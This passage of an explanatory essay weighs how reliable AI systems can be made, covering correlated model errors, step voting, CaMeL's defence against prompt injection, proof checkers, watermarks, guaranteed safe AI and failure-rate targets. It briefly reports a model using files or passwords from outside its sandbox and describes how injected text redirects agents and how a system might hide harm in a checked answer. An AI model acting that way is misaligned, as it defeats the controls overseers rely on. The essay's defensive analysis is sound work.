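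An experiment can therefore show that programs do not fail independently, as Knight and Leveson's did, but showing that joint failures are rare enough takes about as much testing as measuring the whole system directly. The same is true of models. A tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials. If two such models failed independently, they would fail together once in 100 million trials, but confirming that would take about 300 million trials without a joint failure.

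### Errors that language models share

Language models have more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did, since developers often train them on similar data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of up to 349 models and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, were both wrong on about 22% of all questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those.

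More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. They can still make a combined system more reliable because they make fewer errors, but a developer can't expect the remaining errors to be more independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Votes from weaker models may explain part of the gap. But if 15 independent models were each right 75% of the time, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

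On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. All 15 were wrong on the other 1.6%, so even a perfect method of choosing among their answers would fail on about one question in 60.

Averaging numerical estimates has the same problem. If n estimates have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation r, the typical error of their average, compared with that of one estimate, is

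√(r + (1 - r)/n).

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three models' forecasts reduces the typical error by about 8%, and averaging forecasts from any number of similar models reduces it by at most about 12%. The paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.2, averaging three people's forecasts reduces the error by about 32%.

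Part of the correlation in forecasting is unavoidable, because an event that surprises one good forecaster will surprise others too. The legal questions had known answers, so agreement on wrong options is clearer evidence of shared mistakes.

### A million steps without an error

The strongest result in favour of combining unreliable models comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 - 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

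MAKER prompted a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time. Each request contained the rules, a method for finding the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER used in the next request. Requests contained nothing else from the solution, so older text could not interfere with the model's output.

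For each step, MAKER collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 - p)/p)^k).

The observed error rate was on the order of one in 1,000 per answer. The table applies the formula to a rate of exactly 0.1%.

| Lead required (k) | Error per step | Chance of finishing without an error |
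|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-3 | 10^-456 |
| 2 | 10^-6 | 35% |
| 3 | 10^-9 | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system completed every step correctly. By the same formula, a lead of 13 would reduce the error per step below 2^-128.

In theory, that level of reliability was not expensive. MAKER needed at least three answers per step, or about 3.1 million in total. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times longer costs a little over ten times as much. The researchers estimated that using GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered.

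The formula assumes that every step is equally easy and that errors are independent. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. By the rule of three, the full puzzle could still have contained up to about 300 such steps. In the full run, the first two answers were both wrong more often than independence would predict. MAKER reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that had the wrong format or exceeded 750 tokens. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong.

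Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the published samples, the two wrong candidates contain the same illegal move, made after misreading which disk was on top of a peg. They differ only in how they write the resulting position. MAKER counted votes together only if they matched exactly, so it split the wrong votes between them.

The perfect run shows that voting can work over a very long task, but it does not confirm the calculated error of 10^-9 per step. If we treat the steps as independent trials, about a million successes support only an upper bound of 3 × 10^-6 on the error per step.

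The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every step has one correct answer that a program can calculate, so the researchers could measure the model's error rate before starting. They also gave the model a complete strategy, with which the current position and previous move are enough to choose the next move. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to study how reliability changes as a task gets longer.

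In another version, the model divided the problem into parts itself. With enough votes, it solved all the test problems on multiplying two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. These problems required some planning but still had exact answers.

### When some steps are harder

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested step-by-step voting on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping them. They again gave the models the solution strategy and required a lead of three votes. The puzzle needs only a few hundred moves, but the models had much more trouble with it than with the first puzzle.

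| Model | Pieces per side | Moves | Solved with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% |

GPT-5.2 solved the 16-piece puzzle almost every time and never solved the shorter 15-piece one, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. The models made almost no errors on most steps, but were wrong more than half the time on a few. Such steps can exist even when the average error rate is low, and one is enough to make the whole task fail. If a model is right 40% of the time on a step and always makes the same mistake otherwise, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time. Raising the required lead to ten reduces that to under 2%.

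When the model's first answers disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had it predict the next eight moves together, which improved the results. A wrong move often led to a contradiction a few moves later, which gave the model a chance to correct it. With this method, o4-mini solved the 13-piece puzzle 76% of the time. But if all the first answers agree on a wrong move, the system accepts it without looking ahead.

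Different models also had trouble with largely different steps, so a mixed group might do better than copies of one model. This result is more encouraging than the one on legal questions, where models usually chose the same wrong answer. The benefit of mixing models probably depends on the task, so a developer would have to measure how often the models fail together on the intended task.

Votes are hard to count in open-ended tasks because exact matching treats two wordings of the same answer as different. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide which answers are equivalent. That model's mistakes would then affect every vote, no matter how many independent models wrote the answers.

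## Which alignment properties could be held to cryptographic reliability?

An alignment property can realistically have a failure probability near 2^-128 only if a program can recognise a failure and something other than the model, such as a secret key or a fixed checking program, prevents it. The guarantee then does not depend on how the model behaves.

| Property | Can a program recognise a failure? | Depends on the model's behaviour? | Lowest realistic failure probability |
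|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't forge a signature or read encrypted data without the key | Yes | No | 2^-128 per guess, if the scheme is sound |
| Untrusted text can't choose an agent's actions | Yes | No | Zero, if the permission system has no flaws |
| A checker doesn't accept a wrong answer | Yes, for some tasks | No | 2^-128 or zero |
| A watermark detector doesn't flag text from other sources | Yes | No | 2^-128 for long enough texts |
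| The model avoids a precisely defined failure on a given kind of input | Yes | Yes | About 10^-9 in research estimates |
| The model is honest, harmless and well-intentioned | No agreed rule | Yes | No meaningful figure |

### Guarantees from outside the model

Suppose a company's servers carry out an order only if it has a valid digital signature, and the company's AI model doesn't have the signing key. If the best attack is to guess a 128-bit secret, the model is no more likely to forge a signature than any other attacker, whatever its intentions. The same is true of reading encrypted files without the key.

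A capable model could also look for a flaw in the scheme instead of guessing, as Claude Mythos Preview did with HAWK.

A permission system can limit an agent in a similar way. Indirect prompt injection is possible because an ordinary agent uses one model to read both the user's request and outside documents. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates these jobs. It builds on an earlier design by Simon Willison, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

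1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the task.
2. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts information from untrusted documents when the program asks for it.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each piece of data to control how the program may use it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy and blocks any use that the policy forbids.

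Suppose a user asks the agent to email a report to a client whose address is in a document. The planning model writes two steps, finding the address and sending the report, without seeing the document. Hidden text in the document might make the second model, which reads it, return the wrong address, but it can't add a step that deletes files. A policy could also stop the agent from sending the report to an address from an untrusted source. The plan stays the same even if the second model obeys every hidden instruction it reads, so this guarantee doesn't depend on measured attack success rates.

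*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while completing tasks about as well as before. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest. The design is a poor fit for requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because they require the untrusted text to choose the actions.

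Some risks remain even if the separation works, because a permission system doesn't stop harmful actions that its policy permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an ordinary sandbox that lets an agent send email, so an injected prompt can still make the agent leak sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can make finer distinctions because it checks where the data came from, but someone still has to write the right rules. The planning model can also misunderstand an honest request and write a harmful plan that uses only permitted steps.

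CaMeL's policies are Python functions, so they can also have ordinary bugs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that features of CaMeL's programming language make plans hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information goes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* studies how an injection can pass from one agent to another when several work together. If the receiving agent treats the message as a trusted request, its planning model will read the attacker's text.

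A model that finds a key doesn't need to guess it. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 often used files or passwords from outside its sandbox. An agent with permission to use a signing key can also sign the wrong document, and the signature will still be valid.

### Answers that come with proof

Users can also require a model to support its answers with evidence that a simple program can check. Proof assistants such as Lean do this for mathematics. A language model may find a proof by any method, but the checking program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. The checker can be much simpler than the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that a few hundred lines of code are enough for the checker.

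Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained small transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and to prove each answer. For numbers x1 and x2 and an answer y, the proof consists of two whole numbers a and b such that

a × x1 + b × x2 = y.

The verifier, a hand-written program, checks that a × x1 + b × x2 = y and that y divides both x1 and x2. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, with a = -1 and b = 3, because -84 + 90 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. An answer of 12 would fail because 12 doesn't divide 30, and an answer of 3 would fail because a × 84 + b × 30 is always a multiple of 6 when a and b are integers.

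Amit and colleagues distinguish the reliability of the verifier from that of the model. The verifier has a soundness error of at most s if, for every input x, every wrong answer y and every possible prover,

Pr[ the verifier accepts y ] ≤ s.

The prover is whatever supplies the answer and its proof, and it may have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the verifier works. By contrast, the model's verifiability is an average over an input distribution D:

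verifiability = Pr[ the verifier accepts the model's answer to x ], with x drawn at random from D.

For greatest common divisors, s is zero. Amit and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's decisions | 98.9% | 78.3% |
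| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The best proving model failed to prove its answer 4% of the time, or about 2^-4.6, although the verifier could not accept a wrong answer. About 2.6% of the model's answers were correct but came without a valid proof, so a user who relied on the verifier would have rejected them.

For harder problems, the verifier may have to ask the prover random questions, which leaves a small chance of error. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes protocols whose soundness error is 2^-σ for any chosen σ, even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power. Repeating the questioning with fresh random choices reduces the error, as in the Miller-Rabin test.

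This reliability is possible only for tasks where a correct answer is precisely defined. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each task. Replacing the hand-written verifier with a language model would make the approach more flexible but remove the guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that such a verifier may accept a flawed argument or reject a good one when a question is near the limit of its knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the verifier's verdicts were little better than chance. People are imperfect verifiers too, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that its authors' earlier guarantees for human verifiers assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds.

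A valid proof can also establish the wrong property. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and requires a proof that its output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The programmer also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input, and a proof checker can't detect that this condition is missing.

### Watermarks

A statistical watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's text that helps people identify the text's source. In one common design, the model uses a secret key to generate a random-looking number for each possible next token, and these numbers replace the ordinary random choice between tokens. A detector with the key recalculates the numbers and uses them to score each token. The scores average about 1 in text written without the key and higher in watermarked text.

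Suppose the detector reports a watermark when the average score exceeds 1 + ζ. *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) proves that it will wrongly flag an unwatermarked text of L tokens with probability at most

m × e^(-L × (ζ - ln(1 + ζ))),

where m is the number of positions after which the random-looking numbers repeat. The table uses ζ = 1 and m = 1,000.

| Length of text | Chance of a false detection, at most |
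|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.02% |
| 100 tokens | 5 × 10^-11 |
| 312 tokens | 2^-128 |

The developer chooses the watermark key at random, so the false-positive rate doesn't depend on the writer's style or the subject of the text. The rate applies to any text written independently of the key and the watermarked model, but not to passages copied from watermarked text. Designers can also make the rate negligible in the strict sense, as in *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024), where it falls below a negligible function of the security parameter, like an attacker's chance of guessing a cipher's key.

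These proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), for example, treats a hash function as a perfectly random function. Cryptographers often make this assumption, but no real hash function satisfies it exactly.

Detection of watermarked text is harder to guarantee. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) aims to detect text even after someone has altered it, but only if the text has enough entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's choices were. A token chosen with probability 0.5 contributes one bit of entropy, while one chosen with probability 0.99 contributes about 0.014 bits. A 300-token passage could therefore contain 300 bits or only about 4. If a user asks for the exact words of a famous speech, the model has almost no choices in which to hide a pattern.

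A watermark can identify the source of a text with great confidence, but harmful and harmless answers can carry the same watermark.

### Behaviour that a program can check

Developers can often guarantee an alignment property from outside the model if a program can recognise violations before they do any damage. Suppose an agent must never delete files outside its project folder. A program can inspect each command and block the forbidden ones, so the developer doesn't need to know how often the model attempts them.

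Blocking doesn't help when the model has to produce something. If its task is to find software vulnerabilities, for example, a filter can't supply one that the model missed. Developers can only estimate how often the model will fail on a particular input distribution.

We cannot establish a failure probability of 2^-128 for such properties, because even under favourable conditions, testing and rare-event methods can estimate failure rates only down to about 10^-9.

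The system's surroundings can also change after the test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver intervening. As other drivers get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the test record would then no longer show how safe the car is.

### Formalising "never helps cause serious harm"

Honesty, harmlessness and good intentions have no agreed definition that a program can apply. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss how hard it is to ensure that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. A slightly narrower rule, that a model must never help cause serious harm, raises the same problems.

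A developer could start with a list of forbidden words or instructions, which a program can enforce perfectly. But the list doesn't account for the meaning of an answer or the purpose of a request, so the program will miss harmful answers that use other words and may block a doctor's question about poisoning.

A trained classifier can account for more of an answer's meaning. The rule then becomes "never gives an answer that the classifier labels as harmful", but the classifier makes errors. If the developer trains the model to satisfy the classifier, the model may learn to exploit those errors. Dalrymple and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target.

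Human judges could review the answers instead, and they may notice problems that a classifier misses. But they disagree about borderline cases, can't foresee every consequence, and would be too slow to check every answer from a large chatbot service.

A more ambitious attempt would define harm by its causes. The developer could require each answer to satisfy

Pr[ serious harm if the model answers ] - Pr[ serious harm if it refuses ] ≤ t.

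This rule is closer to what people mean by helping to cause harm, because it accounts for whether the user could easily get the same help elsewhere. But a program would need to predict what the user will do with the answer, and someone would have to define serious harm. The threshold t is also hard to choose. If t is one in a million, a service that gives 2.5 billion answers a day could cause up to 2,500 additional serious harms a day without breaking the rule. If t is zero, the model might have to refuse to give a chemistry lesson or directions to a public building.

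The developer could avoid having to predict the world by requiring that the model never give help it believes to be harmful. This requirement doesn't cover harms the model fails to foresee. It also needs a reliable way to find out what a model believes, which Dalrymple and colleagues describe as difficult when people don't understand the model's inner workings. A rule against lying also requires knowing what the model believes, since a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false.

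Another option is to learn the rule from examples of human choices, which is called reward learning. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most sources of data fit several sets of preferences, even with unlimited examples, so two learned rules could agree on every example but disagree about a new request.

The effect of these omissions can be written as

Pr[ serious harm ] ≤ Pr[ the model breaks the formal rule ] + Pr[ serious harm although it follows the rule ].

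Here "serious harm" means harm that the model helped to cause. A filter might reduce the first term to 2^-128, but it would not change the second. Developers can't measure the second term by automated testing either, because that would require a program that recognises serious harm.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to get quantitative guarantees about an AI system's effects, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

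- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For a self-driving car, the world model would include the vehicle, the roads, the weather and other people's behaviour, and the specification would contain traffic and safety rules. As the car drove, software would check whether the world model's assumptions still held, and switch to a backup if they didn't.

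The world model, the specification and the verifier can each be more or less rigorous. World models range from a trained simulator that people can't inspect to a model derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete description of everything people might want. Verifiers range from those that only run informal tests to those that produce a proof people can read and check.

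The guarantee can't be more reliable than the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If a proof covers n steps, the system should meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 - ε)^n.

Over 1,000 steps with an ε of one in a million, this allows a failure probability of up to 0.1%, even if the proof is perfect. Reducing that limit to 2^-128 would require an ε of about 2^-138, and nobody knows a physical environment that well.

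The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal doesn't depend on reaching cryptographic reliability. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by one of the proposal's co-authors, gives the example of a guarantee that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding a certain temperature. It argues that complete certainty and mere estimates aren't the only options, because a proved upper limit on the probability of failure can be useful even if it isn't close to zero.

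### Objections to the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only shifts the problem, because developers would still have to convince people that the world model matches reality. He would rather developers spent the time asking directly which dangers concern them and why those dangers would or wouldn't arise.

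Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because an AI system might predict the world well without giving people a model they can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may not be both accurate and interpretable.

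The co-author's essay adds that a world model can be imprecise and still be safe to use. For example, it can predict that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. If the model includes everything that could really happen, a proof that covers all its possibilities also covers the real outcome. But the system may have to reject many safe actions. If a chatbot's world model treated every user action as possible, the chatbot would have to reject almost every answer.

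Some supporters of formal verification want DNA synthesis machines to make only sequences that have been proven safe. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers don't understand much of the genetic material already in the human body. The essay replies that ruling out infection by a virus doesn't require simulating the whole body, because it would be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. The essay concedes that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies and that the full plan is too hard for current technology. A model of cell entry would also not cover other ways a DNA sequence might cause harm.

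Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a language model with only a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Guaranteed safe AI can avoid part of this problem by checking each proposed action instead of the model. The essay describes a system with an advanced controller and a simpler backup. The verifier only has to show that the next few steps will leave the system in a state the backup can recover from. This could work for an electrical grid, but a chatbot can't take back dangerous information after a user has read it.

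An advanced system might also hide something harmful in a solution that passes the check. The essay suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only acceptable one. The system could then only provide or withhold that solution, a choice that carries at most one bit of information. Most practical problems have many acceptable solutions, so the essay also proposes a looser version that limits how much information the system's choice can carry.

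### Objections to the specification

Critics also doubt that anyone can write a formal specification that captures what people mean by safety. The essay argues that many applications don't need a complete definition. Engineers can specify which states of a power grid or supply chain are unacceptable without describing everything people value. AI tools could also search for surprising cases that meet a draft specification, so people can correct it before use.

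This reply is convincing for systems with a limited purpose, but it doesn't cover chatbots. According to the essay itself, guaranteed safe AI isn't a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. The essay also describes the approach as a way to contain an advanced AI while still getting useful work from it, rather than a way to control its goals or intentions.

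The main public programme in this area has since changed direction. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, originally planned to combine scientific world models and proofs in a "gatekeeper" that would reduce the risks of other AI agents. It wanted guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) reported that it had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part of the programme. It expanded the work on tools to cover more kinds of mathematical assurance, including software and hardware verification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has focused on these tools and their use in cybersecurity since May 2026.

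ARIA attributes the change to rapid progress in AI, not to a failure of the original idea. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* argues that AI agents now write software much faster than people can verify it. Software is also easier to verify than a power grid or a human cell, because the rules of a programming language already provide much of the world model. Engineers still have to specify what the software should do and trust the hardware that runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of their hardware.

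*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their environment in a form that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error of a learned world model, which would give developers a basis for estimating ε. But if developers measure that error by sampling, the rule of three limits how small an ε they can demonstrate.

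## What failure rate would be a reasonable target?

A reasonable target depends on how often people use a system and how much harm each failure would do. For a chatbot that receives billions of messages a day, limiting failures to one a year requires a failure probability of about 10^-12 per message. Keeping the chance of any failure in a decade to at most 1% requires about 10^-15. Both targets are far less strict than 2^-128.

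### Exposure and harm

The exposure N is the number of trials a system will face over a stated period. If each trial fails with probability p, then

expected failures = N × p.

Liu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure probability of 10^-6 per message would produce about 2,500 failures a day. A year's total is about 9.1 × 10^11 messages, so keeping failures to an average of one a year would require a failure probability of about 1.1 × 10^-12 per message.

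For a very serious harm, one a year would be too many. A developer might instead limit the chance that it happens at all. If failures are independent and N × p is small, the chance of at least one failure is almost exactly N × p. Over ten years, N is 9.1 × 10^12. Keeping the chance of any failure below 1% therefore requires

p ≤ 0.01 / (9.1 × 10^12) = 1.1 × 10^-15.

| What the developer will accept | Highest p per message | Power of two |
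|---|---|---|
| 1,000 failures a day | 4 × 10^-7 | 2^-21.3 |
| One failure a day | 4 × 10^-10 | 2^-31.2 |
| One failure a year | 1.1 × 10^-12 | 2^-39.7 |
| A 1% chance of any failure in ten years | 1.1 × 10^-15 | 2^-49.7 |

By the rule of three, showing that a model meets the target of one failure a year would take as many trials without a failure as ChatGPT receives messages in three years. For the strictest target in the table, it would take as many as ChatGPT receives in 3,000 years.

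A smaller system can have a much looser target. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day for one company needs a per-task failure probability p of about 2.7 × 10^-6 to average one failure a year. About 1.1 million trials without a failure could support the claim that p is that low, if the trials represented real use and the grading was reliable.

Not every failure causes harm, so the target also depends on h, the share of failures that lead to the harm in question. The expected number of harms is N × p × h. If one jailbroken answer in 1,000 led to a real injury, a limit of one injury a year would allow a p of 1.1 × 10^-9 instead of 1.1 × 10^-12. But h depends on what users do with the answers, and developers rarely have good data on that.

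### Failures that happen together

These targets assume that failures are independent, but all users of a chatbot may share the same flawed version. Suppose a developer releases a new version every two months, or 60 in ten years. Each version has a 0.1% chance of having a flaw that makes it fail once per million messages, and versions without the flaw never fail.

The average failure probability is then 10^-9. Independent failures at that rate would occur about 2.5 times a day. With the shared flaw, the service has a 94% chance of no failures in ten years and a 6% chance of releasing at least one bad version, which would fail about 2,500 times a day, or 150,000 times before the next release.

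To keep the chance of any failure below 1%, the developer would have to reduce each version's chance of having the flaw to about one in 6,000. That limit depends on the number of versions, not the number of messages, and corresponds to an average p of 1.7 × 10^-10, about 150,000 times higher than the limit for independent failures.

The looser limit is misleading on its own because, under it, 150,000 failures count as no worse than one. The developer also needs a limit on how many failures can occur before someone notices. Withdrawing the bad version after one day would reduce the total from 150,000 to about 2,500.

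### Why the target isn't 2^-128

Cryptographers chose 2^-128 to defeat an attacker who can make an enormous number of guesses in private, not to limit broken keys to a number society would tolerate. At 2^-128 per message, the chance of any failure in ten years of ChatGPT messages would be about 3 × 10^-26, which is far below any limit safety regulators use.

An attacker has to send each attempt against a hosted chatbot through the developer's service, which can count and limit attempts. Cryptographers accept a failure probability of about 2^-40 in some protocols where the attacker can't rehearse, which is almost the same as the probability implied by a target of one chatbot failure a year. The comparison doesn't hold for a model whose weights are public, because an attacker can rehearse on a private copy.

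A reasonable target also depends on the cost of reaching it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a principle that many safety regulators use, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Companies must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this principle, 2^-128 is reasonable for a cipher because lengthening a key takes little extra computation. Reducing a model's failure rate tenfold may take new training, more safeguards and ten times as many tests, so the same principle would justify stopping at a much higher failure rate.

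### Targets in aviation, industry and nuclear power

US aviation rules limit "failure conditions which would prevent continued safe flight and landing" to 10^-9 per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini consider this a reasonable requirement for one of the many critical systems on an aircraft. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 0.1 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

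That calculation implies about 10^8 flight hours for the whole fleet, or about 3,300 per aircraft each year. ChatGPT receives about 10^8 messages in an hour. A target of 10^-9 failures per message, copied from the aviation figure, would allow 2.5 failures a day.

Aircraft manufacturers don't demonstrate 10^-9 by testing their software. The requirement that Littlewood and Strigini cite excludes software faults. The aviation software standard DO-178B, quoted in Littlewood (2000), *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, sets no numerical requirement for software because no method of estimating software error rates was considered trustworthy enough. It recommends development and checking procedures instead. Littlewood accepts that good procedures are necessary, but finds no evidence that they are sufficient for 10^-9. The safety records of recent airliners have since supported the manufacturers'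 claims, but that evidence came only after the aircraft entered service.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Some safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown, act only on demand, while others run continuously. The table gives the failure limits for both kinds and the failure-free experience that Ladkin calculates is needed for 99% confidence.

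| Level | Failures per demand, below | Clean demands needed | Failures per hour, below | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-1 | 46 | 10^-5 | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-2 | 460 | 10^-6 | 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 10^-3 | 4,600 | 10^-7 | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 10^-4 | 46,000 | 10^-8 | 460 million |

Testing can support all four levels for functions that act on demand. For a continuous function at SIL 4, testing a single copy would take about 52,000 years. However, the levels' numerical limits apply to random failures of a complete safety function, including its hardware. IEC 61508 classes software failures as systematic, because they come from design faults, and sets no such limit for software.

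Littlewood considers this distinction misleading. A faulty program fails every time it receives a particular input, but nobody knows when that input will next arrive, so its failures in use are still a matter of probability. The same reasoning applies to a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

The UK's Sizewell B nuclear power station had a software reliability target that people could test. The original target for its primary protection system, which had 100,000 lines of code, was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts reviewed the software's development process, extensive test results, and an automated analysis of the code. The analysis couldn't handle some of the most complex parts, and the tests didn't statistically represent real demands. The experts concluded that this evidence supported a failure rate of one in 1,000, but not one in 10,000. Engineers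 then re-examined the safety of the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 was enough.

Sizewell B therefore got its licence through expert judgement about mixed evidence. Testers only later ran the kind of statistical test that a claim of 10^-4 requires, with about 46,000 demands. The accepted target of 10^-3 is a million times higher than the aviation figure, but a protection system acts only when something else goes wrong. If the reactor needed it once a year, a failure probability of 10^-3 would mean an average of one failure in 1,000 years.

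### Proposed limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold for AI. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training above which a model gets closer scrutiny. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safety measures. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

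They don't propose values for these limits. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally identify the level of ability at which the estimated risk becomes too high. Companies would mainly rely on that capability threshold, because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating the probability of a rare disaster.

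Risk limits from other industries are possible starting points. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 10^-6 a year. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, limits range from 10^-6 to 10^-11 a year. If one chatbot service were allowed all of that risk, its limit per message would be between 1.1 × 10^-18 and 1.1 × 10^-23, or about 2^-60 to 2^-76. No test could come close to demonstrating rates this low, yet even the strictest limit is more than 10^15 times 2^-128.

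The limit also depends on how many kinds of accident it covers. The US space industry used to have separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast during a rocket launch, each set at 30 × 10^-6. It replaced them with a single limit of 10^-4 for all three, which kept the total about the same. An AI developer with separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would also have to check their total.

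In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, takes the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown to be one in ten million a year. He argues from this that the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The columnist Tanit Koch reports Russell's meltdown figure as one in a million, so these numbers are best treated as rough orders of magnitude.

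Russell's argument makes the extinction limit only 10 to 100 times stricter than the meltdown limit, although extinction would be far more than 100 times worse. If a meltdown killed 8,000 people and the acceptable probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for extinction would be about 10^-13 a year. This calculation leaves out the loss of all future generations.

Some people in the industry give estimates far higher than any of these limits. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction. Russell has described AI as 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026),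 he said at a summit in February 2026 that the industry was off by a factor of 10 million to 50 million.

The size of the gap depends on the estimate and the period. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, which is a million times Russell's higher limit if that limit is annual. These estimates are personal judgements, not measured failure rates, and other researchers disagree. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne told Mint that she didn't expect a catastrophe in the next five years.

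### What developers and regulators use now

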